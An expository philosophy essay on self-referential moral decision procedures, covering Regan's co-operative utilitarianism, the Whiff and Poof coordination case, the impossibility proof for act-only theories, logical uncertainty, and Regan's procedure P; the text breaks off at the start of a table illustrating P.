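# Self-Referential Decision Procedures in Moral Theory: Well-Definedness and Logical Uncertainty

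## Moral rules that depend on their own results

Most moral theories give a criterion for right acts and leave people to work out which acts meet it. A few also require an agent to follow a procedure whose instructions refer to that procedure's own outputs, either for other people who use it or for the agent herself. Such a procedure is self-referential. Philosophers came to these procedures through utilitarianism, the family of views on which the rightness of an act depends on how good its consequences are, and in particular through a puzzle about people who need to act together but cannot influence one another. The subject also draws on logic and decision theory, because a self-referential procedure might have no output, or several, and because a person can have the full text of a procedure without knowing what it recommends.

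### Two agents and two buttons

Donald Regan's *Utilitarianism and Co-operation* (1980) contains the most detailed case. It starts from a world with only two agents, Whiff and Poof. Each can push his own button or leave it alone, and neither can influence the other's choice. The numbers below measure the value of the whole resulting world, so they contain no conflict of interest.

| | Poof pushes | Poof does not push |
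|---|---|---|
| **Whiff pushes** | 10 | 0 |
| **Whiff does not push** | 0 | 6 |

Act-utilitarianism (AU) is the theory that an act is right when no other act open to the agent would have better consequences in the circumstances, which include what everyone else does. Regan treats AU as an objective theory, so what Whiff ought to do depends on what Poof in fact does, and not on Whiff's beliefs about Poof, however reasonable. If Poof pushes, Whiff ought to push, because the outcome is then worth 10 instead of 0. If Poof does not push, Whiff ought not to push either, because pushing alone would produce 0 instead of 6. AU gives Whiff no clear direction until somebody specifies Poof's act, and the same is true for Poof with respect to Whiff.

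To *satisfy* a theory, in Regan's usage, is to do what it requires, not just to try to do it or to accept the theory. Both agents satisfy AU if both push, but they also satisfy it if neither pushes, because each has then done the best he could given that the other didn't push. If only one pushes, neither satisfies AU, because the one who pushed should have held back and the other should have joined in. So everyone can satisfy AU whether the outcome is worth 10 or 6. Regan calls AU "indeterminate" for this reason, and he thinks the same is probably true in taxpaying, in saving resources during a shortage, and in many other cases that utilitarians have argued over for years.

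The natural reaction is that both should obviously push. The philosopher J. L. Mackie defended AU in roughly this way, arguing that two rational agents of goodwill who know this about each other will pick the combination with the highest value. Regan agrees that what they should do is in some sense obvious, but denies that AU makes it obvious. Mackie's argument does not use the act-utilitarian principle, and if Poof for some reason does not push, AU requires Whiff not to push.

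Letting the two agents talk does not help much. A commenter on *Co-operative Utilitarianism* (2010), a blog post about Regan's book, objected that act-utilitarians who could communicate would simply agree to push, and that those who could not might act appropriately and still get the worse result. The blogger replied that both might agree to push, perversely fail to, and still each satisfy AU. The commenter seems right that agents who cannot communicate may not be to blame for the worse result. But Regan's objection concerns the objective standard, and there it is hard to dismiss, because two people could each know that the other successfully follows the correct moral theory and still get the outcome worth 6.

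### What a better theory would guarantee

Regan turned the complaint into three properties that a theory might have.

- A theory has **PropAU** if any agent who satisfies it, in any situation, produces the best consequences that he individually can. The situation includes the behaviour of people he cannot influence, and the ways in which people he can influence would respond to him.
- A theory has **PropCOP** if its satisfaction by all agents, in all choice situations, guarantees the best consequences that any pattern of behaviour by everyone could produce. (COP abbreviates "co-ordinated optimization principle", a theory that Regan uses as the pure case.)
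- A theory is **adaptable** if the agents who satisfy it, whoever they are and however many there are, produce the best consequences they can as a group, given what everyone else does.

AU has PropAU more or less by definition, and the 6 in the table shows that it lacks PropCOP. A theory that requires each agent to do his part in whatever pattern would be best if everyone joined in has PropCOP but lacks PropAU. If both agents satisfy it, they push and get 10, but if only Whiff satisfies it and Poof does not push, Whiff pushes and gets 0 when he could have got 6 by not pushing.

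Adaptability entails both of the other properties and is stronger than their combination, because it also covers groups larger than one person and smaller than everyone. Suppose there is a third agent who does not satisfy the theory, and his behaviour leaves Whiff and Poof facing the same table as before. PropCOP no longer applies, since not everyone satisfies the theory. PropAU allows Whiff and Poof to both leave their buttons alone, since each is doing his individual best, but adaptability rules this out.

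### A rule that mentions its own followers

Regan proposes co-operative utilitarianism (CU), which holds that each agent should co-operate with whoever else is co-operating to produce the best consequences, given what the non-co-operators do. An agent first identifies the others who are willing and able to co-operate, then does his part in the best plan for the group. If Poof is unwilling to co-operate and doesn't push his button, Whiff is the only member of his group, and his best plan is not to push. If both are co-operators and recognise each other, the best plan for the pair is to push, which rules out the outcome worth 6.

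The word "co-operators" causes the problem because, for Regan, an agent is available for co-operation only if they are willing, understand the situation, and correctly identify the other available agents. So whether Poof counts as available depends partly on whether Poof is right about Whiff, and vice versa. A rule that mentions "others who follow this rule" makes its result for one person depend on its result for another, and this dependence can be circular.

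This worry is older than Regan's book. In a little-noticed passage, the economist Roy Harrod suggested that before joining a useful practice, one should ask whether it would still be worthwhile if only the sufficiently moral took part. Jonathan Harrison dismissed the suggestion as either circular or self-contradictory. Regan thinks Harrison was wrong about this but right that the difficulties are serious. He gives a step-by-step procedure, P, to show that a theory like CU is logically possible.

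### When the procedure is the standard

Utilitarians have a well-known defence against the charge that their theory is hopeless to apply. Bales (1971), in *Act-utilitarianism*, distinguished an account of what makes acts right from a procedure for making decisions. An act can meet or fail a *criterion of rightness* whether or not anyone can tell, while a *decision procedure* is a method that a person follows to choose. Bales argued that critics who point to difficulties or paradoxes in applying act-utilitarianism confuse the two.

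A criterion of rightness and a decision procedure can point to different acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* uses Frank Jackson's case of a doctor choosing among three drugs for a patient's skin complaint. Drug A will very probably relieve the complaint without curing it. One of drugs B and C will cure the patient and the other will kill him. Judged by results alone, the doctor should prescribe whichever of B and C is the cure, but she cannot tell which it is. Any sensible method would have her prescribe A, the one drug she knows is not the best. The entry uses the case mainly to separate what a person ought to do given all the facts from what she ought to do given her beliefs or evidence. The case also shows why a utilitarian can keep her criterion while admitting that it is no use to the doctor in making this choice.

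CU does not separate the standard from the method in this way. Regan says explicitly that P "not only identifies, it defines" the right act. For him, the right act is whatever P eventually directs when someone applies it correctly, not an act that was already right under some independent theory. He takes the same view of CU.

Regan maintains that the practical difficulty of running P is irrelevant, since he offers it only as a proof that such a theory is possible. Logical difficulty does matter, because P determines which acts are right. An act-utilitarian whose method of calculation is circular can't use it to find the right act, but there still is one, namely the act with the best consequences. If P were circular, there would be no right act. And if correct applications of P could end in two different acts, there would be no further standard for choosing between them. Bales's defence is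 therefore only partly available to a theory like CU. It still answers the complaint that people will find the theory hard to use, but it doesn't cover a paradox that arises in correctly applying the procedure, since that would be a paradox in the theory's account of rightness.

### One answer, none or several

The possible failures appear even in rules for a single agent with a single button. If a rule mentions its own output, one can assume an output, apply the rule on that assumption, and check whether the rule returns the same output. If it does, that output is a *fixed point* of the rule.

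| Rule | Result if one assumes "push" | Result if one assumes "do not push" | Fixed points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push, whatever this rule outputs | push | push | one |
| Do the opposite of what this rule outputs | do not push | push | none |
| Do what this rule outputs | push | do not push | two |

With two possible outputs, the only other rule of this sort is "do not push, whatever this rule outputs", which behaves like the first.

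The second rule is a practical counterpart of the liar sentence, "This sentence is not true." If that sentence is true, it is not true, and if it is not true, it is true. The third rule resembles "This sentence is true", which one can suppose to be either true or false without contradiction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy pairs these two sentences to show that self-reference does not by itself make a paradox. So self-reference alone is not enough reason to reject a moral theory.

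For several agents, a fixed point is an assignment of an output to each agent that the rule returns unchanged. Suppose Whiff and Poof are both given the rule "do whatever the other agent does". This rule has two fixed points, one where both push and one where neither does. But if we start by assuming that Whiff pushes and Poof does not, the rule returns the reverse, and applying it again returns the original assumption, so the outputs alternate forever. Applying a rule repeatedly can therefore fail to reach a fixed point even when the rule has one.

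The two fixed points are also the only two patterns in which both agents satisfy AU, since in this table the best reply to the other agent is always to match him. AU is therefore indeterminate in the same way as the sentence "This sentence is true". Neither pattern contains a contradiction, and AU does not determine that the agents will follow the better one.

A procedure is *well-defined* if it yields exactly one output in every case it is meant to cover. It can fail by yielding no output or by yielding more than one. Computer scientists apply the same standard to programs in Esterel, a language in which a program's signals can depend on one another within a single instant. Kiel University's *Synchronous Languages Lecture 05* defines an Esterel program as logically correct if every possible input allows exactly one consistent assignment of signals. *Causality in the Semantics of Esterel*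 (2010) describes a small program that fails this test because its one signal can consistently be either present or absent. The language's rules exclude the program for that reason, although it contains no contradiction.

### Not knowing what follows from what one knows

Suppose now that a procedure is well-defined. An agent might still not know its output, and her ignorance would be of an unusual kind.

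Someone asked for the millionth digit of pi will probably give each of the ten digits a chance of about one in ten, unless she has looked it up. Her uncertainty resembles uncertainty about a coin that has landed under a cup, but she could resolve it by calculation alone, because the definition of pi already determines the digit. She lacks only the time or patience to work it out. *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (Yuan, 2016) opens with a version of this question that nobody can look up, about digit number 10^100.

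The same contrast applies to procedures. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) describes a computer running an algorithm that an onlooker knows completely. She might be unsure of its output because the input depends on a coin toss she did not see. This is *empirical uncertainty*, and thinking alone cannot remove it. Or she might be unsure because the program works out whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is odd or even, and she has not done the calculation. This is *logical uncertainty*, which *Embedded Agency* (2019) defines as uncertainty about the consequences of one's own beliefs. Most real situations involve both. Standard probability theory deals only with empirical uncertainty, because it assumes a reasoner already knows everything that follows from what she knows.

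Whiff could easily be in the second position. Suppose that he and Poof both follow the same long written procedure, that Whiff knows this and knows the table, and that neither has worked through the procedure for this case. Whiff has full information about Poof's character and motives, but he does not know what the procedure outputs, and he still has to decide what to do about his button. *Embedded Agency* describes logic as the best tool for thinking about self-reference and probability as the best tool for thinking about decisions, and Whiff needs both to reason well.

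His position also differs from that of someone guessing a digit of pi. The digit stays the same whatever anyone estimates it to be, but a procedure's instructions can depend on how likely its followers are to push. If the instruction is "push if the followers of this procedure will probably push", a high estimate leads them to push and a low one leads them not to, so either estimate proves correct. If the instruction is reversed, every estimate makes itself wrong. A recommendation may therefore change when it is fed back into the procedure that produced it. A recommendation is *settled* if further evaluation of the procedure, including evaluation that takes the recommendation into account, would not change it.

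Anyone who builds or judges such a theory must therefore answer three questions. Does the procedure give exactly one output in each case it is meant to cover? How should an agent reason and act before she knows the output? And when is a recommendation settled, so that she can stop evaluating and follow it?

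## Does a moral theory need to mention how people decide?

A theory that mentions its own followers might have no output, or several, so it would be better to avoid the self-reference if possible. Regan calls a theory adaptable if the people who satisfy it always produce the best results they can as a group, and he argues that no theory that requires only acts can be adaptable. This shows that an adaptable theory has to require something besides acts like pushing a button, but not that it has to mention itself. CU's decision procedure is Regan's proposal for that further requirement.

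### Theories that ask only for acts

Regan calls a theory *exclusively act-oriented* if whether an agent satisfies it depends only on which act he does from a list such as "push" and "don't push". How he decides and what he is trying to achieve make no difference. AU is exclusively act-oriented, so when Poof doesn't push, Whiff satisfies AU by not pushing, even if he decided by tossing a coin. A theory that required people to *try* to follow the best set of rules would not be exclusively act-oriented, because someone who was trying could satisfy it while doing something dreadful.

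The border is not sharp. Regan would class trying to high-jump seven feet with pushing, even though it is a kind of trying, because it is a fairly specific piece of behaviour. He never gives a general definition and relies on a condition for the button case alone. Whatever one assumes about Poof, an exclusively act-oriented theory must pick out at least one of Whiff's two acts, and Whiff satisfies the theory if and only if he does an act that it picks out. The same goes for Poof. The theory may pick out both acts, which leaves the agent free to choose, but if it picked out neither, he could not satisfy it.

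Some theories do fail in that way. Regan considers a version of the "what if everyone did that?" test that evaluates each of Whiff's acts by supposing that he and everyone who would then be in the same circumstances did it. Other people's behaviour counts as part of one's circumstances. Suppose Poof doesn't push. If Whiff pushes, nobody else is in his circumstances, and pushing alone is worse than not pushing. If Whiff doesn't push, Poof is in the same circumstances, and it is worse for neither to push than for both to push. So whatever Whiff does is wrong, and Regan rejects the theory as intolerable.

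### The impossibility proof

Regan uses Whiff and Poof's table to derive a contradiction from the assumption that some theory T is both adaptable and exclusively act-oriented. Because T is adaptable, it has PropAU (anyone who satisfies it does the best he individually can) and PropCOP (if everyone satisfies it, the result is the best possible).

1. Let Poof not push. T picks out at least one act for Whiff, and Whiff satisfies T by doing any act it picks out.
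2. Pushing alone would yield 0 instead of 6, so PropAU rules out satisfying T by pushing. T must pick out not pushing, and nothing else.
3. The table is symmetrical. So if Whiff doesn't push, Poof satisfies T exactly when he doesn't push either.
4. Now let neither agent push. Both satisfy T, and they get 6 when they could have had 10. T therefore lacks PropCOP, which contradicts the assumption that it is adaptable.

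When the other agent doesn't push, PropAU alone makes not pushing necessary for Whiff to satisfy T. The restriction to acts makes it sufficient too, because T can't require anything else of him. A theory without this restriction could require Whiff not to push and also require something more of him.

Regan thinks the argument extends to voting, taxpaying, saving resources and most other cases utilitarians argue about. But it does not cover every case in which AU is indeterminate. Suppose the outcome is worth 10 if both push and 6 otherwise. If neither pushes, both satisfy AU, because neither could improve the outcome by pushing alone. Yet the simple rule "push, whatever the other agent does" is adaptable in this case, because pushing never makes the outcome worse. In the original table, pushing alone lowers the value by 6, and no simple rule of this sort is adaptable.

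### Repairs that do not work

A defender of act-only theories might let Whiff's instructions depend on how Poof decides, not just on what Poof does. Regan replies by supposing that Poof decides by tossing a coin, and the result is not to push. PropAU still requires T to direct Whiff not to push, and T still can't restrict how Whiff arrives at that choice. So Whiff may toss a coin too. If both tosses result in not pushing, both agents satisfy T and get 6.

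Both agents could still get 6 even if everyone were required to use an infallible method for finding the act that AU requires, and to do that act. This requirement would stop people from satisfying AU by accident. But when neither agent pushes, not pushing is what AU requires of each of them, so both could use the method correctly and not push.

A cleverer version of T requires Whiff to push if Poof is using a perfect decision procedure for T, and vice versa. Two agents who both use such a procedure will then both push. Regan objects that this definition is circular, because a perfect procedure for T is one that finds what T requires, and what T requires depends on which procedures are perfect for T. He allows that someone might specify the procedure first, without mentioning T, and then define T by reference to it, but he suspects that this would lead to something like CU. The procedure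 would then no longer be just an aid to an act-only theory.

The economist John Harsanyi came close to a different solution when he suggested that utilitarians should treat people whose behaviour they can predict as "rigid", and do their part in the best pattern for the remaining "flexible" people. Regan imagines a case in which each agent knows the other is not going to push. Each then treats the other as rigid and himself as the only flexible agent, so neither pushes, and both have done what Harsanyi's suggestion requires. An observer can't tell from behaviour alone whether someone is a co-operator doing the best he can given what others will do, or was never going to co-operate.

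### Contrived theories that escape

The proof does not apply to some theories, including a few that Regan constructs himself. One requires each agent to push if the other pushes. If the other doesn't push, the agent must not push either, and must meanwhile think of a number larger than any the other is thinking of. Another version replaces this mental task with a physical one, in which each agent must move his finger further from his button than the other moves his.

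Both versions are adaptable in the button case, assuming that the numbers and the fingers have no effects of their own. If both people push, both satisfy the theory and get 10. If neither pushes, at most one of them satisfies it, because they can't both have the larger number. Anyone who does satisfy it has done the best he could given what the other did. Regan says that similar theories could be adaptable in every possible case.

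He still finds them unsatisfactory, and gives three reasons for thinking CU is different. First, CU requires everyone to follow its procedure all the time, whereas the larger number is an improvised response to behaviour the theorist dislikes. Second, any number of people can carry out CU's procedure together, but only one person can have the largest number. Third, the number requirement makes the theory adaptable by artificially restricting who counts as satisfying it, while CU's procedure guides people to the desired behaviour.

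The last reason matters most. If two selfish people hold back, CU doesn't get them more than 6 either, and it too classes them as not satisfying the theory. The theories differ when two people try to comply. Under CU they look for each other, recognise each other as co-operators and push, whereas under the number theory they get no help reaching the better outcome and may end up competing over numbers. So adaptability isn't enough to recommend a theory, since anyone can secure it with a requirement that nobody has reason to care about.

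### Matching the output without running the procedure

A theory that told you only to do the act that CU would direct you to do if you applied it correctly would avoid prescribing a method, but it couldn't be adaptable. It asks only for acts, and the proof shows that no such theory is adaptable.

Regan shows how the shortcut fails. Suppose Whiff and Poof are both selfish, and self-interest leads each of them not to push. If Whiff applied CU, he would discover that Poof is unwilling to co-operate, and CU would direct him to make the best of it by not pushing. He is already not pushing, so he satisfies the shortcut. By the same reasoning, so does Poof, and they get 6. Neither satisfies CU itself, which begins by requiring each agent to hold himself ready to do his part with whoever else is co-operating.

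The shortcut considers each agent separately. It covers the case where Whiff applies CU while Poof stays selfish, and the reverse, but not the case where both apply it. Changing it to "do the act CU would direct if everyone applied it" would require Whiff to push even when Poof refuses to, so the theory would no longer satisfy PropAU.

Under CU, unlike under an ordinary criterion of rightness, it matters to other people whether an agent runs the procedure or only matches its output, because what CU directs Poof to do depends on whether Whiff is running the procedure. Two people may act the same way, both pushing or both not pushing, and still differ in what they make right for each other. Regan therefore prefers to define the right act as the one CU *does* direct when an agent successfully follows it, and thinks it misleading to speak of the act it *would* direct.

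Adding CU to the agents' options doesn't help either. Suppose we apply AU to the choice between "push", "don't push" and "follow CU". If Poof doesn't push, Whiff gets the same result from not pushing as from following CU, so AU permits both. The same is true for Poof if Whiff doesn't push. So if neither pushes, both satisfy the enlarged AU, and the outcome is again worth only 6.

### Sobel's two readings

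Regan's properties describe what happens when people satisfy a theory. Sobel (1985), in *Utilitarianism and Cooperation*, distinguished an indicative and a subjunctive reading of that description. On the indicative reading, PropCOP concerns situations in which everyone actually satisfies the theory. On the subjunctive reading, it concerns what would result if everyone were to satisfy it. Sobel is nearly certain that Regan intends the subjunctive reading, because Regan writes that universal satisfaction "would guarantee" the best consequences.

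But the subjunctive reading is ambiguous. We could imagine everyone satisfying the theory together. Or we could work out what would satisfy the theory in each person's actual circumstances, and imagine everyone doing those things at once. Suppose Whiff is going to push and Poof is not. Given what the other is doing, AU requires Whiff not to push and Poof to push. If both did so, they would swap places and get 0 again, and neither would be doing what AU requires in the new circumstances. Any theory with PropAU has this problem, whether or not it is exclusively act-oriented. Sobel therefore argues that no theory, including CU, can have both PropAU and this version of PropCOP.

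I don't think this damages the proof.

Adaptability concerns people who satisfy a theory together, which the agents in the swap do not do. Sobel accepts that CU, unlike AU, combines PropAU with the version of PropCOP that concerns joint satisfaction. Regan's argument also works on that version, because when neither agent pushes, both already satisfy T, and we can see what results from their satisfying it without imagining a different world. Regan does lose a smaller claim, that requiring the best results from all the satisfiers as a group is equivalent to requiring them from every subgroup as well. Sobel finds that this equivalence holds only on the indicative reading.

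Sobel's other objection is harder to dismiss. He believes that AU and CU agree about each individual's acts, so that in any situation the acts that would satisfy AU are the same ones that could form part of satisfying CU. He concedes that this would be difficult to demonstrate, and invites doubters to construct a case in which the two diverge. The button case fits this claim, since under both theories Whiff should do whatever Poof does. The theories differ only about combinations of acts, since both agents can satisfy AU by not pushing but can't both satisfy CU that way. Sobel infers that solving co-ordination problems is no reason to prefer CU to AU. He suggests that, at most, CU might appeal to a utilitarian God as a law for His subjects.

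Regan can accept the agreement about individual acts. His proof relies on something close to it, because PropAU requires an adaptable theory to agree with AU wherever AU permits only one act. But he can't present CU as correcting AU's verdict on what Whiff should do, given what Poof is doing. CU gives Whiff a task to carry out before he acts, and if Poof carries it out too, both will push. Whether this is an improvement depends on whether we judge a theory by its verdict on one person, with everyone else's behaviour fixed, or by what happens to the people who satisfy it. Regan uses the second standard, and Sobel gives a reason to doubt that it is what someone facing a choice needs.

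The term "exclusively act-oriented" also lacks a definition. Raymond Frey complained in a 1983 review that this leaves unclear whether every earlier utilitarian theory is exclusively act-oriented, and gave R. M. Hare's two-level theory as an example. Sobel thinks the complaint is fair, but that the problem can be fixed by examining the few doubtful theories one at a time. Hare's theory has neither PropAU nor PropCOP, and isn't meant to have either.

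### Obligations for groups

Earl Conee's 1983 review of the book offers a more direct way to avoid prescribing a procedure. As Sobel describes it, Conee's theory gives obligations like AU's to groups as well as individuals, even unorganised groups. If neither Whiff nor Poof pushes, each has met their own obligation, but the pair has not met its obligation, because it could have produced 10. These obligations can't conflict when everyone pursues the same value, because in the best overall pattern any improvement by a smaller group would also improve the whole, so no such improvement is possible.

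So a theory can have versions of both properties without specifying how people decide. This limits Regan's result to theories that direct individuals. But Conee's theory gives individuals much the same directions as AU. When Poof doesn't push, Whiff meets his own obligation by not pushing, and only the pair is at fault. Two strangers who can't communicate can't deliberate as a pair, so it is unclear who is supposed to act on the pair's obligation. Regan can fairly reply that he wanted a theory that gives each person something to do about the problem.

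### Requiring attitudes, or adding reasons

In *Consequentialism and Coordination Problems*, Portmore (2013) agrees with Regan that a theory of acts alone can't handle cases like this one, but he doesn't think the remedy is a decision procedure. He imagines people who are like us except that a "C" appears on their foreheads when, and only when, they want everyone to co-operate. Coop will push only if he knows that his partner, Uncoop, wants to co-operate. If Uncoop pushes just because his commanding officer has ordered him to, no "C" appears, Coop doesn't push, and the result is 0. They can get 10 only if Uncoop both pushes and wants to co-operate.

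Portmore therefore makes attitudes fundamental. On his view, people must have the attitudes they have decisive reason to have, and must do whatever they would be sure to do if their attitudes were permissible. Uncoop has decisive reason to want mutual co-operation, because it would have the best consequences, and given that desire, he ought to intend to push.

In this example, though, a desire affects what the other person does, which Regan's original case rules out. Without the letters, Whiff and Poof might both want to co-operate, correctly believe that the other won't push, and so intend not to push. Each intention seems permissible by Portmore's test, because pushing alone would yield 0. Both agents would then satisfy his theory and get 6. Regan's definition of adaptability ignores any direct effects of using the procedure, and Portmore sees no reason to want adaptability in that sense,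 so he may not mind this result. But for anyone who does want it, requiring good attitudes isn't enough to secure it.

He also objects that CU requires beliefs that some agents can't form, and credits the point to a 1984 article by Barley. An infant might be able to intend to push a button while lacking the concepts to think about the best pattern of behaviour. Regan had already answered part of this. He says that anyone who meets the minimum standards for being a moral agent can form the beliefs, and that strictly CU need only require people to formulate the right propositions and act on them. If they can't tell which propositions are right, they are no worse off than an act-utilitarian who can't tell which act is best. This seems a good enough answer about infants, but it does not cover Barley's other example, an agent whose brain a mad neuroscientist has wired so that he can't form the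 belief. To deal with a related difficulty, Regan considers weakening CU to "satisfy CU if possible", but admits that the weaker theory would not be adaptable.

Woodard (2019), in *Taking Utilitarianism Seriously*, instead argues that act consequentialism overlooks our reasons to contribute to good patterns of action, which exist alongside our reasons to do good with each act. On the button table, such a reason could favour Whiff's pushing even when Poof does not push. If it outweighed the reasons against pushing, Whiff would push alone and get 0, so the theory would lack PropAU. If it were outweighed, and the theory still required only acts, both agents could satisfy the theory by not pushing. The proof doesn't refute Woodard's view, because he denies that making things go better is the only reason for acting, so he need not insist on PropAU. Regan similarly tells readers who think a moral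 theory should concern only acts that they can keep that restriction only if they give up either PropAU or PropCOP.

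## Writing the procedure so that it is not circular

In *Utilitarianism revised* (1936), Roy Harrod proposed a test for joining useful practices such as keeping promises, which do a lot of good when most people follow them. Keeping one particular promise can still do slightly more harm than good, which counts as a loss under what Harrod called the crude utilitarian principle. He first refined that principle by asking a sophisticated version of "What if everyone did that?" This is presumably why the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* (2003) lists him among the writers often classed as rule-consequentialists, who judge acts by rules and rules by their consequences. His second refinement, for practices that not everyone follows, was to ask whether the gain would outweigh the loss if only moral people took part. Harrod expected the objection that people are only more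 or less moral, so he settled for those "sufficiently moral to act disinterestedly in this kind of case".

Jonathan Harrison charged in the early 1950s that Harrod's test is circular or self-contradictory, and it can seem so under either of two definitions of "moral people". If moral people are those who do what they ought to do, an agent must know who they are to find out whether she ought to keep her promise, but to know who they are, she must already know whether people like her ought to keep their promises. If moral people are simply those who keep promises, and there are too few of them for the practice to be worthwhile, then under Harrod's test they ought to stop. Once they stop, the group that the test is about no longer exists.

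Harrod's wording avoids both versions, because one can tell that a person is disinterested without knowing what she ought to do. But disinterested people can misjudge the situation, and there is little point in planning with someone who will do the wrong thing from good motives. If the rule also requires co-operators to be right about the situation and about one another, it may become circular again.

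### Who counts as a co-operator

Regan describes how co-operation between Whiff and Poof can fail. Poof might be selfish. He might mean well but wrongly think that the best plan is for Whiff to push alone. Or he might mean well and understand the table, but wrongly believe that Whiff is selfish. He could also be wrong about what Whiff believes about him, or about what Whiff believes Poof believes, and so on without limit.

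Pushing is not enough for co-operation either. If both agents are selfish and push because each mistakenly thinks it serves his own interests, they get 10, but they have co-operated only "in spite of themselves". Regan concludes that co-operation involves a potentially infinite hierarchy of the agents' beliefs about one another, though he doesn't think anyone has to hold infinitely many beliefs. The agents need the right motives, some minimum of true beliefs from the bottom of the hierarchy and no false ones higher up, and then each has to do his part.

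David Lewis's account of conventions contains a similar hierarchy, and both he and Regan drew on Thomas Schelling's work on co-ordination. Lewis and Schelling, however, took it for granted that everyone involved wants to co-ordinate and understands the problem. A moral agent can't assume this, and has to find out who the other players are before there is a game to play. So CU requires each agent to go through roughly five steps:

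1. Hold yourself ready to do your part in the best plan for the co-operators, whoever they turn out to be.
2. Identify the other agents who are available to co-operate.
3. Ascertain how everyone else is behaving, or is disposed to behave.
4. Identify the best plan for the co-operators, given that behaviour.
5. Do your part in it.

An agent who finds nobody else available ends up doing what AU requires.

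Identifying the co-operators is the difficult step. Each agent has to check other people's judgements about himself, and this checking might be circular or never end. Each must also check that his fellow co-operators are right about how the non-co-operators behave, which seems to require everyone to know already who the non-co-operators are. And since co-operators have to act correctly as well as think correctly, Whiff apparently needs to know whether Poof will push before he can count Poof as a co-operator. If he knew that, he could simply apply AU, and CU would be redundant.

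Regan responds by constructing a more exact procedure, for which he sets seven requirements:

1. Each agent can follow it individually.
2. It is logically possible for an agent to follow it successfully whatever the others do.
3. Any number of agents can follow it successfully at once, from none to everyone.
4. It is not circular.
5. It requires only finitely many steps.
6. Each successful follower identifies as co-operators exactly the other successful followers.
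7. It is adaptable.

Requirement 3 excludes contrived theories like the one about the largest number. Requirement 2 may be hard to meet if some people respond perversely to how others decide.

Words like "identify" and "ascertain" here mean only having a correct belief, however the agent came by it. Sobel is equally permissive about how followers of CU might come to have true beliefs about each other; they could be told, or they could guess. It doesn't matter when an agent forms the belief, so Whiff can be right today about a decision that Poof makes tomorrow. Regan addresses the procedure to people at a particular time, so Jones on Tuesday and Jones on Wednesday are two agents who may have to co-ordinate. He also assumes that there is always a single best plan, and sketches a separate revision for ties.

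### The false starts

An agent's *partners* are the people she currently regards as co-operators. She and her partners form her *group*, and everyone else is an *outsider*. Regan's first attempt, FS#1 (for "false start"), is close to the five-step sketch. The agent must be willing to do her part, and must take as partners everyone who is also willing and is trying to follow FS#1. She then finds out how the outsiders behave, identifies the best plan for her group, and does her part in it.

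If Whiff and Poof both satisfy FS#1, they push and get 10. If Poof is unwilling to follow it, Whiff treats him as an outsider and chooses the best response to whatever he does. FS#1 fails when Poof tries to follow it and makes a mistake. Suppose each is willing and knows that the other is, but Poof wrongly concludes that the best plan is for Whiff to push while he himself holds back. Whiff follows FS#1 perfectly and pushes, so the outcome is worth 0. He could have secured 6 by holding back, but FS#1 did not require him to check whether Poof had planned correctly.

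FS#2 therefore adds a check, step 4′, between making the plan and acting on it. The agent considers whether any partner has made a mistake in choosing partners, in working out how outsiders behave or in making the plan. If so, she drops that partner and plans again. Whiff would now catch Poof's mistake about the plan. But Poof can also make a mistake in the check itself. Suppose he plans correctly and then wrongly decides that Whiff has not. He drops Whiff, expects him to hold back, and holds back too. Meanwhile Whiff checks Poof's work as far as the plan, finds nothing wrong and pushes, so they get 0 again.

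FS#3 adds step 4″, in which agents check one another's work from step 4′. An agent can then make his first mistake at 4″. Each new check creates a new opportunity for error, so removing every such opportunity this way would take infinitely many checks, which nobody could complete.

The check could be made to cover itself, as in Regan's step 4\*, which requires an agent to drop any partner who has made a mistake at an earlier step or is making one at step 4\*. This stops the regress but makes the procedure circular. Whether Whiff should drop Poof depends on whether Poof is making a mistake at 4\*. That depends on whether Poof should drop Whiff, which in turn depends on whether Whiff is making a mistake at 4\*. So nobody can work out what 4\* requires of Whiff without already knowing the answer.

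If neither agent has made an earlier mistake and each keeps the other as a partner, it is consistent to suppose that both are right. But it is equally consistent to suppose that both are wrong, since each would then be keeping a partner who was making a mistake.

Now suppose that Whiff keeps Poof while Poof drops Whiff. If Poof is right, Whiff must be making a mistake. Whiff's only possible mistake is to keep someone he should have dropped, so Poof must be making a mistake after all. If Poof is wrong, Whiff is making no mistake. Whiff is then right to keep Poof, so Poof can't be making a mistake either. Step 4\* therefore resembles "This sentence is true" when both agents keep each other, and the liar sentence when only one does.

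### The procedure P

Regan's procedure P also contains checks and loops, but it has no step in which agents look for mistakes made in that same step. Here is a paraphrase.

- **Step 0.** Count everyone else as a partner. From here on an agent only removes people, so she never has to decide whether to readmit anyone.
- **Step 1.** Remove anyone whose decision-making is improper in form. This means anyone who fails to go from step 4 to step 5, who leaves step 5 or 6 for a step that doesn't match his own belief there, or who reaches step 7 and then goes on deliberating or acts against his own latest plan. Without this step, someone could change his mind at the last moment, after everyone else had finished checking.
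- **Step 2.** Take your remaining partners and yourself as your group, and everyone else as outsiders. Since partners can drop out later, agents have to redraw this line on each pass.
- **Step 3.** Ascertain how the outsiders behave, because the best plan depends on it.
- **Step 4.** Identify the best plan for your group, given that behaviour.
- **Step 5.** Ascertain whether any partner makes a mistake at a previous step or fails to attempt one. If so, remove everyone who does and return to step 2. Otherwise go on to step 6. This catches bad planning, and also removes people who never tried to follow P in the first place.
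- **Step 6.** Ascertain whether any partner goes back to step 2 again. If so, remove the partners who don't, and go back yourself. Otherwise go on to step 7. This keeps an agent from acting while a partner is still deliberating and could make a new mistake.
- **Step 7.** Do your part in the latest plan.

Steps 1 and 6 together replace the infinite series of checks. Suppose a partner reaches step 5 without a mistake and then wrongly decides that someone else has made one. Because he has passed the test of form, he will act on his false belief by returning to step 2. His partners can notice his return at step 6 without judging the belief, and they go back too. When they next reach step 5, his false belief belongs to a previous step, so they can remove him for it.

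Someone might also stop too early, believing that everyone is finishing when some of his partners are starting another round. Step 6 covers this by removing partners who stop while others continue, since those who stop won't catch later mistakes.

### A partner who plans badly

A case with three agents, Whiff, Poof and Clod, illustrates P. The outcome is worth 12 if all three push, 6 if Whiff and Poof both hold back (whatever Clod does), and 0 otherwise. Whiff and Poof make no mistakes. Clod is willing to co-operate, but when he makes a plan he wrongly concludes that the other two should push while he holds back.

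If all three are trying to follow FS#1, Whiff and Poof see that Clod is willing and count him as a partner. They correctly identify the best plan for three, which is for everyone to push, so they push. Clod holds back, and the outcome is worth 0. Whiff and Poof have satisfied FS#1, yet given what Clod did, they could have achieved an outcome worth 6.

Under P, Whiff needs two passes.

| Step | Whiff's first pass | Whiff's second pass |
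|---|---|---|
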